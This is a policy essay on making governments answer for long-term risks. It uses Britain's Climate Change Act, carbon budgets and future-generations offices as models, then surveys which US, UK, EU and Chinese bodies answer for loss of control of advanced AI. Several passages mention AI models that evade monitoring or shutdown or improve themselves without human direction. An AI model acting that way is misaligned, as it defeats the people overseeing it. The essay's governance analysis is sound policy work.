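Ten years later, many more companies report. The task force that grew out of Carney's proposal found that 58% of the companies it reviewed made at least five of its 11 recommended disclosures for fiscal 2022, up from 18% two years earlier. Only 4% made all 11. Some evidence suggests that disclosure also changes behaviour. Downar and colleagues (2021) found that British companies that had to publish their emissions cut them by about 8% compared with similar European companies. Mésonnier and Nguyen (2021) found that French investors subject to a disclosure law reduced their funding of fossil fuel companies by about 40% compared with investors the law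 did not cover. Other investors may have bought the securities they sold, so the effect on emissions was probably smaller.

Political support for disclosure rules has since weakened. The SEC adopted a climate disclosure rule in March 2024 and stopped defending it in court a year later. In December 2025 the European Union agreed to exempt most of the companies that its reporting law would have covered.

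Another limit of disclosure is that it gives a bank little reason to care about climate damage to anyone else, even though it can show the bank its own possible losses. Mark Roe's distinction between short-termism and selfishness helps explain this. Carney said in 2015 that disclosure could bring action forward only if governments' policies were credible. In March 2025, on his first day as prime minister of Canada and about six weeks before an election, he scrapped the consumer carbon tax. He kept the carbon price for industry, but investors who had relied on the consumer tax had to reconsider their plans.

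### How the Climate Change Act works

Britain's *Climate Change Act 2008* is an attempt to make climate policy credible for longer than one government lasts. It is a commitment device against time inconsistency, and it works in steps:

1. The Act gives the secretary of state a duty to ensure that net UK emissions in 2050 are at least 100% below their 1990 level. The original figure was 80%, which Theresa May's government raised in 2019.
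2. For every five-year period, the secretary of state must set a carbon budget, a limit on total net emissions. The deadline is about eleven and a half years before the period starts.
3. The Climate Change Committee, an independent body of experts, first advises on the level. A minister who chooses a different one must publish the reasons, and Parliament then votes.
4. The minister must prepare policies that he or she considers will meet the budgets, and report them to Parliament.
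5. The committee reports on progress every year. Under the part of the Act titled *The Committee on Climate Change*, the minister must reply by 15 October, though the government can extend the deadline.
6. Campaigners can ask the High Court to decide whether the minister has complied.

The seventh carbon budget became law in June 2026 and runs until the end of 2042, giving the government a planning horizon of sixteen and a half years. Between the passing of the Act in November 2008 and the vote on the seventh budget, eleven people held the responsible ministerial post, one of them twice. They stayed only about 18 months on average, little more than half as long as the managers of US weapons programmes. The duty belongs to the post, so each new minister took it on automatically.

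The courts have enforced the Climate Change Act twice. According to Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does* (2025), the High Court ruled in July 2022 that the government's plan was unlawful because it did not explain in enough detail how it would meet the target. The government published another plan in March 2023, which the court also ruled unlawful in *Friends of the Earth v Secretary of State for Energy Security* (2024). Linklaters' *UK High Court rules approval of government's Carbon Budget Delivery Plan* explains that the minister had assumed every policy would deliver in full, which the evidence did not justify. The court ordered a new plan within 12 months and later allowed more time because of the 2024 election. In October 2025, a Labour minister published the replacement for the plan, which a Conservative minister had approved.

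This is a better handover than any office in Washington or Whitehall managed for pandemics. The personal consequences for ministers are much weaker, because the Act sets no fine and a minister who neglects a budget for 2038 will almost certainly have left office by then. The Act also provides no money, and the minister can't order the transport or housing departments to do their share.

### Emissions, coal and the Act

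The government's page *Carbon Budgets* gives the limits and the results so far, in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026) assesses the fourth, fifth and sixth budgets.

| Period | Year set | Limit | Result or outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–12 | 2009 | 3,018 | Met, 1% below the limit |
| 2013–17 | 2009 | 2,782 | Met, 14% below |
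| 2018–22 | 2009 | 2,544 | Met, 15% below |
| 2023–27 | 2011 | 1,950 | Well on track |
| 2028–32 | 2016 | 1,725 | Credible policies in place |
| 2033–37 | 2021 | 965 | Plans with few or moderate risks cover about three-fifths of the cuts |
| 2038–42 | 2026 | 535 | Too early to judge |

The last two limits also include Britain's share of international aviation and shipping.

Britain's emissions in 2025 were 407 million tonnes, half their 1990 level, but the Climate Change Committee thinks the government is moving too slowly. Britain has promised under the Paris Agreement to cut emissions by 68% from 1990 levels by 2030. The policies that the committee considers reasonably reliable would leave it 64 million tonnes short, and the annual pace of cuts would have to almost double to meet the target.

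Britain can be on track for its legal budgets but off track for 2030 because ministers set the fourth and fifth budgets before the country adopted its net zero target. Setting a limit twelve years ahead gives companies time to plan, but the limit can be out of date when it takes effect. The plan for the sixth budget, like the Pentagon's five-year programme, leaves its most doubtful promises to later years, when somebody else will be in charge. It relies on technology that removes carbon dioxide from the air for 17% of the reductions between 2031 and 2037, with little detail on how to build enough of it.

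It is hard to say how much of the fall in emissions came from the Act. Electricity accounts for almost half of the fall since 2008. Coal generated about two-fifths of Britain's electricity in 2012, and the last coal power station closed in September 2024. European pollution rules forced some old plants to close, renewable power became cheaper, and Britain added its own carbon tax on power stations in 2013. Leroutier (2022) estimated that this tax reduced the sector's emissions by 20–26% a year on average between 2013 and 2017. In the House of Lords debate recorded in Hansard's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026), the minister said that emissions trading had played a key role in ending coal power.

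The United States had no comparable national law, yet coal's share of its electricity fell from almost half in 2008 to about a sixth in 2023, largely because gas became cheap. Much of Britain's decline in coal power would probably have happened without the Act, though coal might not have fallen to zero. Defenders of the Act can fairly reply that it gave ministers a reason to introduce the carbon tax and support wind farms.

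Sectors without such an easy substitute are a harder test. Emissions from road and rail transport rose by 2.7% in 2025, and those from farming and land use have barely changed in recent years. Growth in heat pump installations in existing homes slowed sharply. A legal target seems to help most when a specific tax, subsidy or ban follows it.

### Climate laws in 133 countries

In *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions from national climate legislation*, Eskander and Fankhauser (2020) looked for the effect of climate laws across 133 countries between 1999 and 2016. In simplified form, their model was

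log(emissions ÷ GDP) = country + year + b₁ × recent laws + b₂ × older laws + other factors + error

Each recent law (up to three years old) was associated with about 0.78% lower emissions per unit of GDP, and each older law with about 1.79% lower emissions. At that rate, a country with ten older laws would emit about 17% less for the same output. Eskander and Fankhauser estimated that climate laws prevented 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions over the whole period, about one year of the global total.

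Acts of parliament had more effect than executive orders, and laws worked better in countries with a strong rule of law. Both results fit the British experience, in which courts made ministers rewrite their plans. But governments that pass climate laws may already be cutting emissions for other reasons. The country term doesn't rule this out, because it removes only differences between countries that stay constant over time. The study also counted subsidies for renewable energy alongside framework acts like Britain's, so its average is weak evidence about either type alone.

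### The repeal pledge and the seventh budget

The Act has lasted under eight prime ministers, most of whom supported it. In October 2008, 465 MPs voted for it and only five Conservatives voted against, according to Carbon Brief. David Cameron, then leader of the opposition, had pressed a reluctant Labour government to introduce it.

That agreement has ended. On 2 October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act if her party won the next election. The Conservative Party's *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025) argues that the Act forces ministers to adopt policies that raise energy bills, make people poorer and drive out industry, and proposes a strategy that puts cheap energy first. Carbon Brief replies that the Act leaves the choice of policies to the government. This is legally correct, but the Conservatives have a point, because a minister whose plan falls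 short of the Act's targets can lose in court and then has to find the missing emissions cuts.

The House of Commons approved the seventh budget on 24 June 2026 by 238 votes to 94 (CIBSE Journal, *MPs approve new target to cut carbon by 87% by 2042*). Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens supported it, while the Conservatives and Reform UK opposed it (Holder, 2026, *A decisive moment*). The budget came into force on 26 June, four days before the legal deadline. The minister Katie White warned MPs against leaving hard decisions to "another Parliament, another Government or another generation" (Hansard, 2026, *Climate Change*).

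The Energy Security and Net Zero Committee's *Zero sum game* (2026), a September report by MPs, attributes the loss of consensus to the gas price shock and the rising cost of living. In the poll it cites, about 60% of the public still supported the net zero target and about a quarter opposed it. Three-quarters of the opponents expected the target to leave them worse off.

A government with a majority could repeal the Act through an ordinary bill, and the next general election is due by August 2029, more than eight years before the seventh budget period begins. The record so far shows that the Act can hold broadly willing governments to their commitments, which is useful but easier than restraining a government determined to escape it, a test the Act has not yet faced.

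Contracts may be more durable than the Act. The government guarantees prices to new wind and solar farms by contract for 15 or 20 years. Repealing the Act would leave these contracts in force, and a later government that broke them could expect to pay compensation.

### Offices for people not yet born

Another approach is to give future people a representative inside the state. Israel, Hungary, Wales and Finland have tried this, but they gave their representatives very different powers.

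| Office | Powers | Term | Effect on decisions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | Demand information from ministries, comment on bills and delay them while it prepared an opinion | 5 years | Bargained over drafts, so hard to trace to one decision | Parliament appointed no successor in 2006 and repealed the law in 2010 |
| Hungary's ombudsman for future generations | Investigate complaints, inspect documents, go to court | 6 years | Helped stop a straw-burning power station near the Tokaj vineyards | Became a deputy to a general ombudsman under a 2011 reform |
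| Future Generations Commissioner for Wales | Review public bodies and make recommendations they must answer | 7 years | Opposed a motorway around Newport that the government cancelled in 2019 | Still operating |
| Finland's Committee for the Future | Question the government about its long-term report; rarely handles bills | 4 years, with each parliament | Has a government report on the future to examine every term | Temporary in 1993, permanent since 2000 |

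The Israeli commissioner, the retired judge Shlomo Shoham, had no formal veto. But a short delay can be as effective as a veto when a government is rushing to pass its budget, so ministries had a reason to negotiate with him. Members of parliament came to resent the interference and the cost, and they let his post lapse when the term ended.

Hungary's ombudsman for future generations, Sándor Fülöp, lost his independent office after a new government won enough seats to rewrite the constitution. The government merged all the specialist ombudsmen into one office, so it was not singling him out. The new constitution mentions future generations several times, but their representative now has less power.

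In Wales, the commissioner's influence on the motorway decision is open to dispute. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, argued that the road was incompatible with the Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015. Mark Drakeford, the first minister, rejected the road against a planning inspector's advice, but said its cost alone would have been enough to stop it. Howe's argument probably made the decision easier to defend.

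The Finnish committee has 17 members from across the parties and takes no power from anyone, which helps explain why it has lasted more than thirty years. Its influence on legislation appears modest.

The offices that could directly delay or challenge decisions lost their independence, while those that mostly advise have survived. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and national politics explains some of the difference. But an office that can obstruct ministers needs protection from them, and neither Israel nor Hungary provided enough. The British committee has no veto, so it has avoided this problem. It gets attention because ministers must respond publicly to its findings by a set date.

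### What a similar law for AI could measure

The Climate Change Act depends on a unit that almost everybody accepts, the tonne of carbon dioxide. A tonne has about the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, and governments publish totals every year. The link from emissions to harm is also fairly well understood. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2021 that each further 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 0.45°C. AI risk has no agreed unit, and forecasts of when it will become severe differ by decades.

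Computing power is the most obvious substitute, because companies can count it and regulators can check it against sales of chips. But as algorithms improve, the same amount of computing power achieves more each year. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, a limit on computing power set eleven and a half years ahead would allow models about 300,000 times larger in effective scale. A carbon budget would not work either if each tonne did three times as much damage as it had the year before.

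Other measures have different weaknesses.

| Possible measure | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task a model can complete | Independent evaluators already publish it | Covers tidy tasks better than messy ones |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | Close to the danger that worries forecasters most | Relies on companies' private data |
| Time needed to shut a system down in a drill | Officials can measure it and improve it | A real emergency may not resemble the drill |
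| Lead time of a safeguard compared with the time left | Shows whether preparation will finish in time | Depends on a disputed forecast |

The last measure looks the most useful for a government. A ministry could list its main protective measures, estimate how long each would take, and subtract that from the time left under a cautious forecast. If the forecast gives 12 months and a measure takes 21, as it would through the Pentagon's ordinary budget route, the margin is minus nine months. People would argue about the forecast, but they could see which measures are late under almost any forecast. The drill is a good check on the ministry's estimates.

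The timetable would also have to be much shorter. The British government had 113 days to answer the progress report of 24 June 2026, long enough for an AI company to release another model. An annual report could still cover staffing, money and laws, but a sudden rise in capability needs a trigger like those in the companies' safety frameworks, with a reply due within days or weeks.

Much of the Act's procedure would work for AI risk even without a perfect unit of measurement. An independent body could publish its advice, a minister could have to explain any departure from it, and the duty could pass automatically to the next minister. Court review is the part most likely to weaken. In 2024 the judge could compare the promised emissions cuts with a number set in law. Without such a number, a court could check whether the minister had considered the evidence but would struggle to decide whether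 the plan was good enough.

### Binding people who have not voted

Laws like this also face a democratic objection. Voters in 2040 will have their own priorities, and it is not obvious why a parliament elected in 2024 should decide them. Thomas Jefferson made this argument in a 1789 letter to James Madison, writing that the earth belongs "to the living" and calculating that every law should expire after 19 years. The seventh carbon budget barely falls within that limit, and the net zero target, set 31 years ahead, exceeds it.

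Opponents of the seventh budget made modern versions of the case in the House of Lords, according to Hansard. Lord Redwood said governments should not try to predict more than ten years ahead because nobody can do so. Another peer, an unpaid director of the campaign group Net Zero Watch, asked whether the Climate Change Committee was now the real government of Britain, and complained that members had an hour and a half to discuss a 400-page document.

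The complaint about scrutiny is fair, and more time for debate would address it. The claim about the committee is weaker, because ministers set the budgets and Parliament votes on them. Cameron had wanted an independent body with the power to adjust targets, but the Labour government refused. Later voters can also elect a party that promises repeal, as they might in 2029. The Act makes that party explain itself and win a majority, a much lighter restriction than a constitutional ban.

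Inaction also binds later voters, who can repeal a carbon budget but can't undo their predecessors' emissions. Some climate policies limit their choices too, since people in 2040 will still be paying for wind farms and power lines that ministers chose in 2026. But they could stop building more, whereas melted ice sheets would take many thousands of years to recover.

Loss of control over AI would be an extreme case, because later voters might have no effective choices left. That gives today's parliament a strong reason to protect their ability to decide, but little reason to fix detailed technical limits for 2038, because AI forecasts have often changed within a single year. A law could require each government to publish its preparations, answer to an independent body and pass these duties to its successor. Later voters could still change the policy, provided they did so openly.

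## Who in government answers for risks from advanced AI

Since December 2025, US law has required officials to prepare for AI more capable than anything now in use. The law covers only the defence department and expires at the end of 2027. Britain has moved this work to the centre of government, the European Union has given it to a regulator, and China has divided it among several agencies.

### The AI Futures Steering Committee

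In section 1535 of the defence policy act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the secretary of defence to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The section lists 13 members. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior officer in the US military, co-chair the committee. The other members are the deputy heads of the armed services and the National Guard, four under secretaries, including the one in charge of the budget, and the department's AI chief.

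The committee has to write a policy for adopting AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones and for limiting their risks. These include artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches human experts across most fields. The committee must also forecast the technology's development over several time horizons, study what rival countries might do with it, and propose ways for people to override AI systems. Congress also asked for measurable goals so that the results could inform the department's budget.

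The committee must meet at least once every three months. The deputy secretary has to send its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part.

It is unclear whether the committee has ever met. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public evidence up to 30 June that the department had set it up on time or held a meeting, and no report of one seems to have appeared since. They did not think this was necessarily a cause for concern, because the department doesn't have to announce either step. But on 14 May, six weeks after the deadline, the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, gave Congress a written statement that doesn't mention the committee, although he is a member by law. *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) does mention more than 60,000 AI agents on the department's own platform.

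At least one senator, Indiana Republican Jim Banks, has tried to keep the committee moving. He wrote to Hegseth in March to ask for a staff briefing within 60 days. In the letter, which appears in Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), he presents the committee as important to competition with China. According to Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026), Banks wanted the committee to identify China's most influential people in AI, examine Chinese security practices and investigate how someone might sabotage a frontier model. The committee could answer all of these reasonable questions without considering how the US military might lose control of its own systems.

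Even if the committee started on time, it would meet only three or four times before its report is due. It has no staff or budget of its own, so Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy members will send subordinates, who might write a report that satisfies Congress but postpones the harder disagreements.

The department's record with a similar group supports that worry. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) covers GAO's review of the department's work on responsible AI. GAO found that the division in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan were still incomplete in April. Its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other priorities, including guidance on generative AI.

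The report is also due at a bad time for the budget. A new measure proposed in it would ordinarily receive no funding until October 2028, nine months after the committee ceases to exist.

One argument for letting the committee expire is that an end date makes Congress decide whether the arrangement still suits the latest forecasts. Basumallik and colleagues recommend considering short expiry dates for detailed rules on autonomous weapons for much the same reason. But the argument is weaker for a body that monitors a risk, because nobody automatically takes over the monitoring when the body closes. If the AI Futures Project is right, the committee will disband just as AI becomes able to replace the best human researchers.

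### A longer-lived team for models already in use

Congress gave more time to a team that checks the AI models the department already uses. Section 1533 requires the team to write a department-wide framework covering performance, testing, security and ethics (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). The framework is due in June 2027 and the first assessments of major systems in January 2028. The team lasts until the end of 2030. It must also brief Congress within 30 days of each main milestone, so a missed deadline is much easier to notice than one missed by the steering committee.

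A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, and systems that exist solely for research or testing don't count. Under this rule, the department doesn't have to assess an experimental model with thirty users, even though it might be more dangerous than a chatbot with a million users.

Both groups must also work within a strategy that puts speed first. In a January 2026 memo, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He may be right about some military uses, since an army that adopts a useful tool late can lose lives. But he settled in advance a question that Congress asked the steering committee to study.

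Outsiders now find it harder to see who does what. In September President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", and the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office. In late November, Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's website now named only Stanley and his deputy. An anonymous source said that several other senior posts were empty and that the director of Maven, the department's main AI system for planning operations and choosing targets, had left that job. Spokespeople would not confirm who ran Maven.

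### What the fiscal 2027 bill adds

Congress could extend the steering committee in the next defence policy act, which was not yet law in early December. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212, a week after Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in protest at the war in Iran (Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). As of 3 December, Senate leaders hoped to pass the act together with a stopgap funding law before money ran out on 11 December (Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*).

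The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of its AI provisions does not mention the steering committee. The Senate bill would instead put the Defense Department's review process for autonomous weapons and AI into law, with standards for human judgment and testing, a list of prohibited uses and a central record of incidents. It would also require security standards for AI agents and a department-wide system for using those agents "at scale and speed". *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the provisions as a framework that stresses human responsibility while largely endorsing the Pentagon's embrace of autonomous weapons.

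The incident record could give a department a count of near misses to show budget officials who doubt the danger, and it could let later officials read about accidents that happened before they arrived.

Pat Harrigan, a Republican from North Carolina, made a stronger proposal. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed a permanent "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the department's AI chief. Its staff would define levels of advanced AI, run war games about crises, write response plans and look for gaps in the department's legal powers. At least half of the technical staff would need graduate-level training or similar experience.

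The amendment would also require annual reports on the number of posts authorised and filled, how many people leave and how long they stay. Few laws require such reports. Had such a rule applied to the responsible AI division, Congress would have learned about its seven empty posts without an audit. The initiative's goals focus heavily on competition with China, and one of its tasks is to assess whether the department should build artificial general intelligence itself. Its head might therefore end up promoting the technology while guarding against it. It is not clear whether the House adopted the amendment.

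### A risk report every ten years

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of that year's defence act. It told the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess threats that could seriously set back human civilisation, including threats from emerging technology. The assessment covers the next 30 years, an unusually long planning horizon for an American law.

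RAND carried out the assessment for the department. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues published it in October 2024 as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, about ten months after the act's reporting deadline. They covered asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change and AI. They expected overall risk to grow in the coming decade, and thought AI could be a danger itself and make several of the others worse. But they found the likelihood and consequences of an AI catastrophe highly uncertain, which gave the department little basis for planning.

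Congress asked for an updated report only every ten years, so the next is due around the end of 2033. That interval is sensible for supervolcanoes but too long for AI, where forecasts can change within months.

The act also required Homeland Security to add a strategy for catastrophes to federal emergency plans and test it in an exercise. It is unclear whether the department has finished either. The strategy mostly concerns food, water, communications and other basic needs after a disaster has begun. FEMA can help people survive a long power cut, but it has no authority over a company whose model caused one. FEMA has also lacked stable leadership, with at least three acting heads during 2025.

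### The White House and the Commerce Department

The president's advisers can act much faster than these laws require. In a June 2026 memorandum, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to Basumallik and colleagues, whereas the House bill would allow a year. The memorandum also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to revise their buying rules so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models. A president who wanted safeguards that urgently could presumably order them the same way.

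In October, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took over the White House's AI portfolio (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). He is well placed to hear about foreign programmes and stolen models, but he also has to coordinate the country's 18 intelligence agencies, which is normally a full-time job. The post of AI "czar" dates only from January 2025, when David Sacks took it, and it exists at the president's discretion. Congress created the pandemic office by law, and that office still stood empty for a year, so an AI post without the same protection could disappear even more easily.

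Part of the government's technical expertise on frontier models is in the Commerce Department, where the Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the main point of contact between AI companies and the government. The center tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration also assigned the center to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks.

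Lutnick told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. This focus makes sense because testers can measure whether a model helps someone write an exploit, and a small staff can't study everything. But nobody will be able to demonstrate the worst forms of loss of control until they happen. The centre could still study early signs, such as models that evade monitoring.

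The American arrangements assign responsibility for preparing the military for advanced AI, caring for survivors of a catastrophe and testing models for weapons risks. None of them clearly makes one official responsible for preventing loss of control of a civilian system, although loss of control would probably begin in such a system because private companies build the most capable models.

### Loss of control in Britain

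For a while, Britain had a department well suited to answer for the risk. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, created in February 2023, ran AI policy and contained the AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests frontier models and studies how people might lose control of them. The government confirmed in February 2026 that the department also kept a register of AI risks. A risk register normally records how likely each danger is, how much damage it could do, what officials are doing about it and who is responsible. The department did not publish this one, so outsiders could not check what it recorded about loss of control.

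AI also appears in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which the government published in July 2025 to help officials plan for 26 long-term problems. A chronic risk gradually weakens the economy, public services or security, unlike an emergency such as a flood. The label fits people's growing dependence on AI fairly well, but is much less suited to a system that escapes its operators' control over a weekend. An official who knows AI mainly as a chronic risk may therefore prepare for gradual harm and not for a sudden loss of control.

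In July 2026, the government broke up the department. The AI Security Institute moved to the centre of government, and a Cabinet-level minister took charge of AI. The department had lasted about three and a half years and had at least three secretaries of state, who served an average of less than fourteen months each.

On 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Prime Minister Andy Burnham would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction and called for an international agreement that people must always keep control of it.

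It is unclear who now holds the risk register. The AI minister's officials, the institute or the Cabinet Office's risk specialists could plausibly have it, and it may well have moved with the people who maintained it. The government could easily clarify this in a parliamentary answer.

### Promotion or dispersal?

Supporters of the reorganisation can argue that it moved responsibility for the risk higher in government. A prime minister can tell the defence, energy and health ministries to prepare for an AI emergency, but a science secretary can't. The Covid-19 Inquiry criticised lead departments for this weakness. The institute's researchers also no longer have to go through a middle-ranking ministry to warn Downing Street if, for example, they find that a new model can evade shutdown. Some forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so these advantages could matter more than a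 tidy organisational structure.

A critic would answer that the government has split up a responsibility that one department used to hold. Different people may now oversee the register, the institute, the minister and the committee, and each can assume that another is dealing with the long term. Reorganisation is also expensive. The Institute for Government's *Creating and dismantling government departments* (Durrant and Tetlow, 2019) estimates that a new department costs about £15 million in its first year, plus up to £34 million in lost productivity while staff adjust. Much of that loss comes from staff working out their new jobs, which here would take time away from monitoring AI models.

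Cabinet committees are also easy to abolish. Boris Johnson's government got rid of the ministerial committee on threats and hazards in July 2019, about six months before Covid reached Britain. A prime minister's personal interest helps a great deal while it lasts, but the next prime minister may care about something else.

Both sides have a point, because the move improved authority and probably made handover worse. It looks like a reasonable trade-off if the danger is close, provided the committee meets and someone is responsible for the register. But it would be a bad one if the danger is decades away, because the arrangement depends heavily on the people now in office. The committee was five days old on 5 December, far too new to judge.

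Neither the committee nor the minister has gained new powers over AI companies. The institute examines models because developers let it, and it can't stop a release. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). Until Parliament passes such a bill, a British minister who learned of a dangerous model could pressure its developer, but would have to find an existing law, probably written for another purpose, to stop it.

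### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office has the legal powers that the British institute lacks. It supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, which places extra duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk". A model falls into that group by default if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add others. The industry's code of practice lists loss of control among the risks its signatories must assess.

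Under the act, the Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and require access to it, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can tell the developer to reduce the danger, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. A scientific panel of independent experts can also alert the office to a danger, so the office does not have to rely entirely on what companies report. The office therefore has more authority and better access to information than the British and American bodies.

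The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, but could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, more than five years later. Legislators added those rules during the negotiations, when they realised that the original proposal had largely missed such models. The Commission's AI Office can now respond to a new model without new legislation, so its next response should be much faster.

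Staffing is one of the weaker points of the European Commission's AI Office. When the office opened in 2024, the Commission planned to employ more than 140 people there, and in 2025 it reported more than 125. These staff also promote AI research, support European companies and work on robotics. Only one of the office's original five units dealt specifically with AI safety. A company can release several models in the time it takes a regulator to recruit one specialist, and frontier developers pay specialists far more.

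Responsibility within the Commission is less clear than the AI Office's name suggests. The office is part of the Commission's digital department and is not independent, and the Commission takes the formal decisions. Commissioners serve five-year terms and must also consider trade, industry and relations with Washington. To withdraw an American model from the market, the head of the office might need support from people who are more concerned about tariffs.

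### China's plans and China's officials

China plans further ahead than any of these governments, at least on paper. Its latest five-year plan runs from 2026 to 2030, and the Communist Party sets some goals for 2035 and 2049. The National Development and Reform Commission, the agency that draws up the five-year plans, said on 3 November 2026 that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. Such standards would normally cover development, testing, release and withdrawal.

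It is odd for the planning agency to be responsible for the risk, because it also promotes the industry's growth. It shares the work with other agencies. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, leads on generative AI. It can prevent a release, because developers must pass its security assessment before they offer many services to the public. Other ministries deal with industry, science and policing. Seven agencies signed China's first rules on generative AI, issued in 2023.

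Many of those rules concern content that the Party dislikes rather than loss of control. The second version of China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, published in September 2025 under the internet regulator's guidance, does list loss of control as a risk. But the framework is advisory, and it does not make one named official responsible for that risk.

China's experience with environmental targets suggests that longer plans can make it clearer who is responsible, but only under certain conditions. The plan for 2006–10 set a binding target to cut the energy used per unit of economic output by about 20%. The central government divided the target among the provinces and judged their leaders partly on whether they met it, so each governor was responsible for a specific figure. The country came close, with a reported fall of 19.1%. But as the 2010 deadline approached, some local governments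 cut electricity to factories and even homes to reach their share, much as American agencies rush to spend their remaining budgets in September, before the fiscal year ends.

Individual officials also tend to change posts well before the plans end. In *Authoritarian Environmentalism Undermined?* (2014), Sarah Eaton and Genia Kostka found that leading local officials in China typically changed posts every three to four years. They argued that this made officials prefer quick, visible projects to harder changes. A short tour may have the same effect on an American programme manager.

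Top officials can serve longer. Zhuang Rongwen became head of China's internet regulator in 2018 and still held the post seven years later, while Britain had many technology ministers over the same period. But outsiders can't tell whether he or anyone else would suffer for neglecting a distant danger from AI. The Party can punish officials severely, though it usually does so for corruption, disloyalty or a disaster that has already occurred. Without an agreed unit for measuring AI risk, Beijing would also struggle to assign each official a share of the responsibility for it.

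### The six tests applied to government bodies

These ratings rest on public documents and are necessarily rough. A question mark means that public evidence does not settle the point.

| Body | Authority | Money | Information | Time in post | Personal consequences | Handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Futures Steering Committee | Senior members, but it only studies and proposes | None of its own | ? | Varies by member | None in section 1535 | None; expires 31 December 2027 |
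| US Homeland Security and FEMA, under the 2022 act | Emergency plans, not AI companies | ? | Full report every ten years | Short for FEMA's heads in 2025 | None in the act | Duty stays with the posts |
| White House AI lead | Depends on the president's backing | ? | Strong on foreign threats | As long as the president wishes | Dismissal | ? |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Tests by agreement | Depends on annual funding | Good if companies cooperate | ? | ? | ? |
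| UK AI minister and Cabinet committee | Strong over ministries, weak over companies | ? | Close to the institute | ? | Political | ?; register's holder unclear |
| UK AI Security Institute | Research and advice | ? since the transfer | Good if companies cooperate | ? | ? | Survived the department's break-up |
| EU AI Office | Strong, but the Commission decides | EU budget, modest staff | Legal right to documents and models | ? | ? | Duties set in law |
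| China's planning agency and internet regulator | Strong, but shared | ? | ? | Can be long at the top | Potentially severe, ? for AI risk | Plans continue, ? for AI risk |
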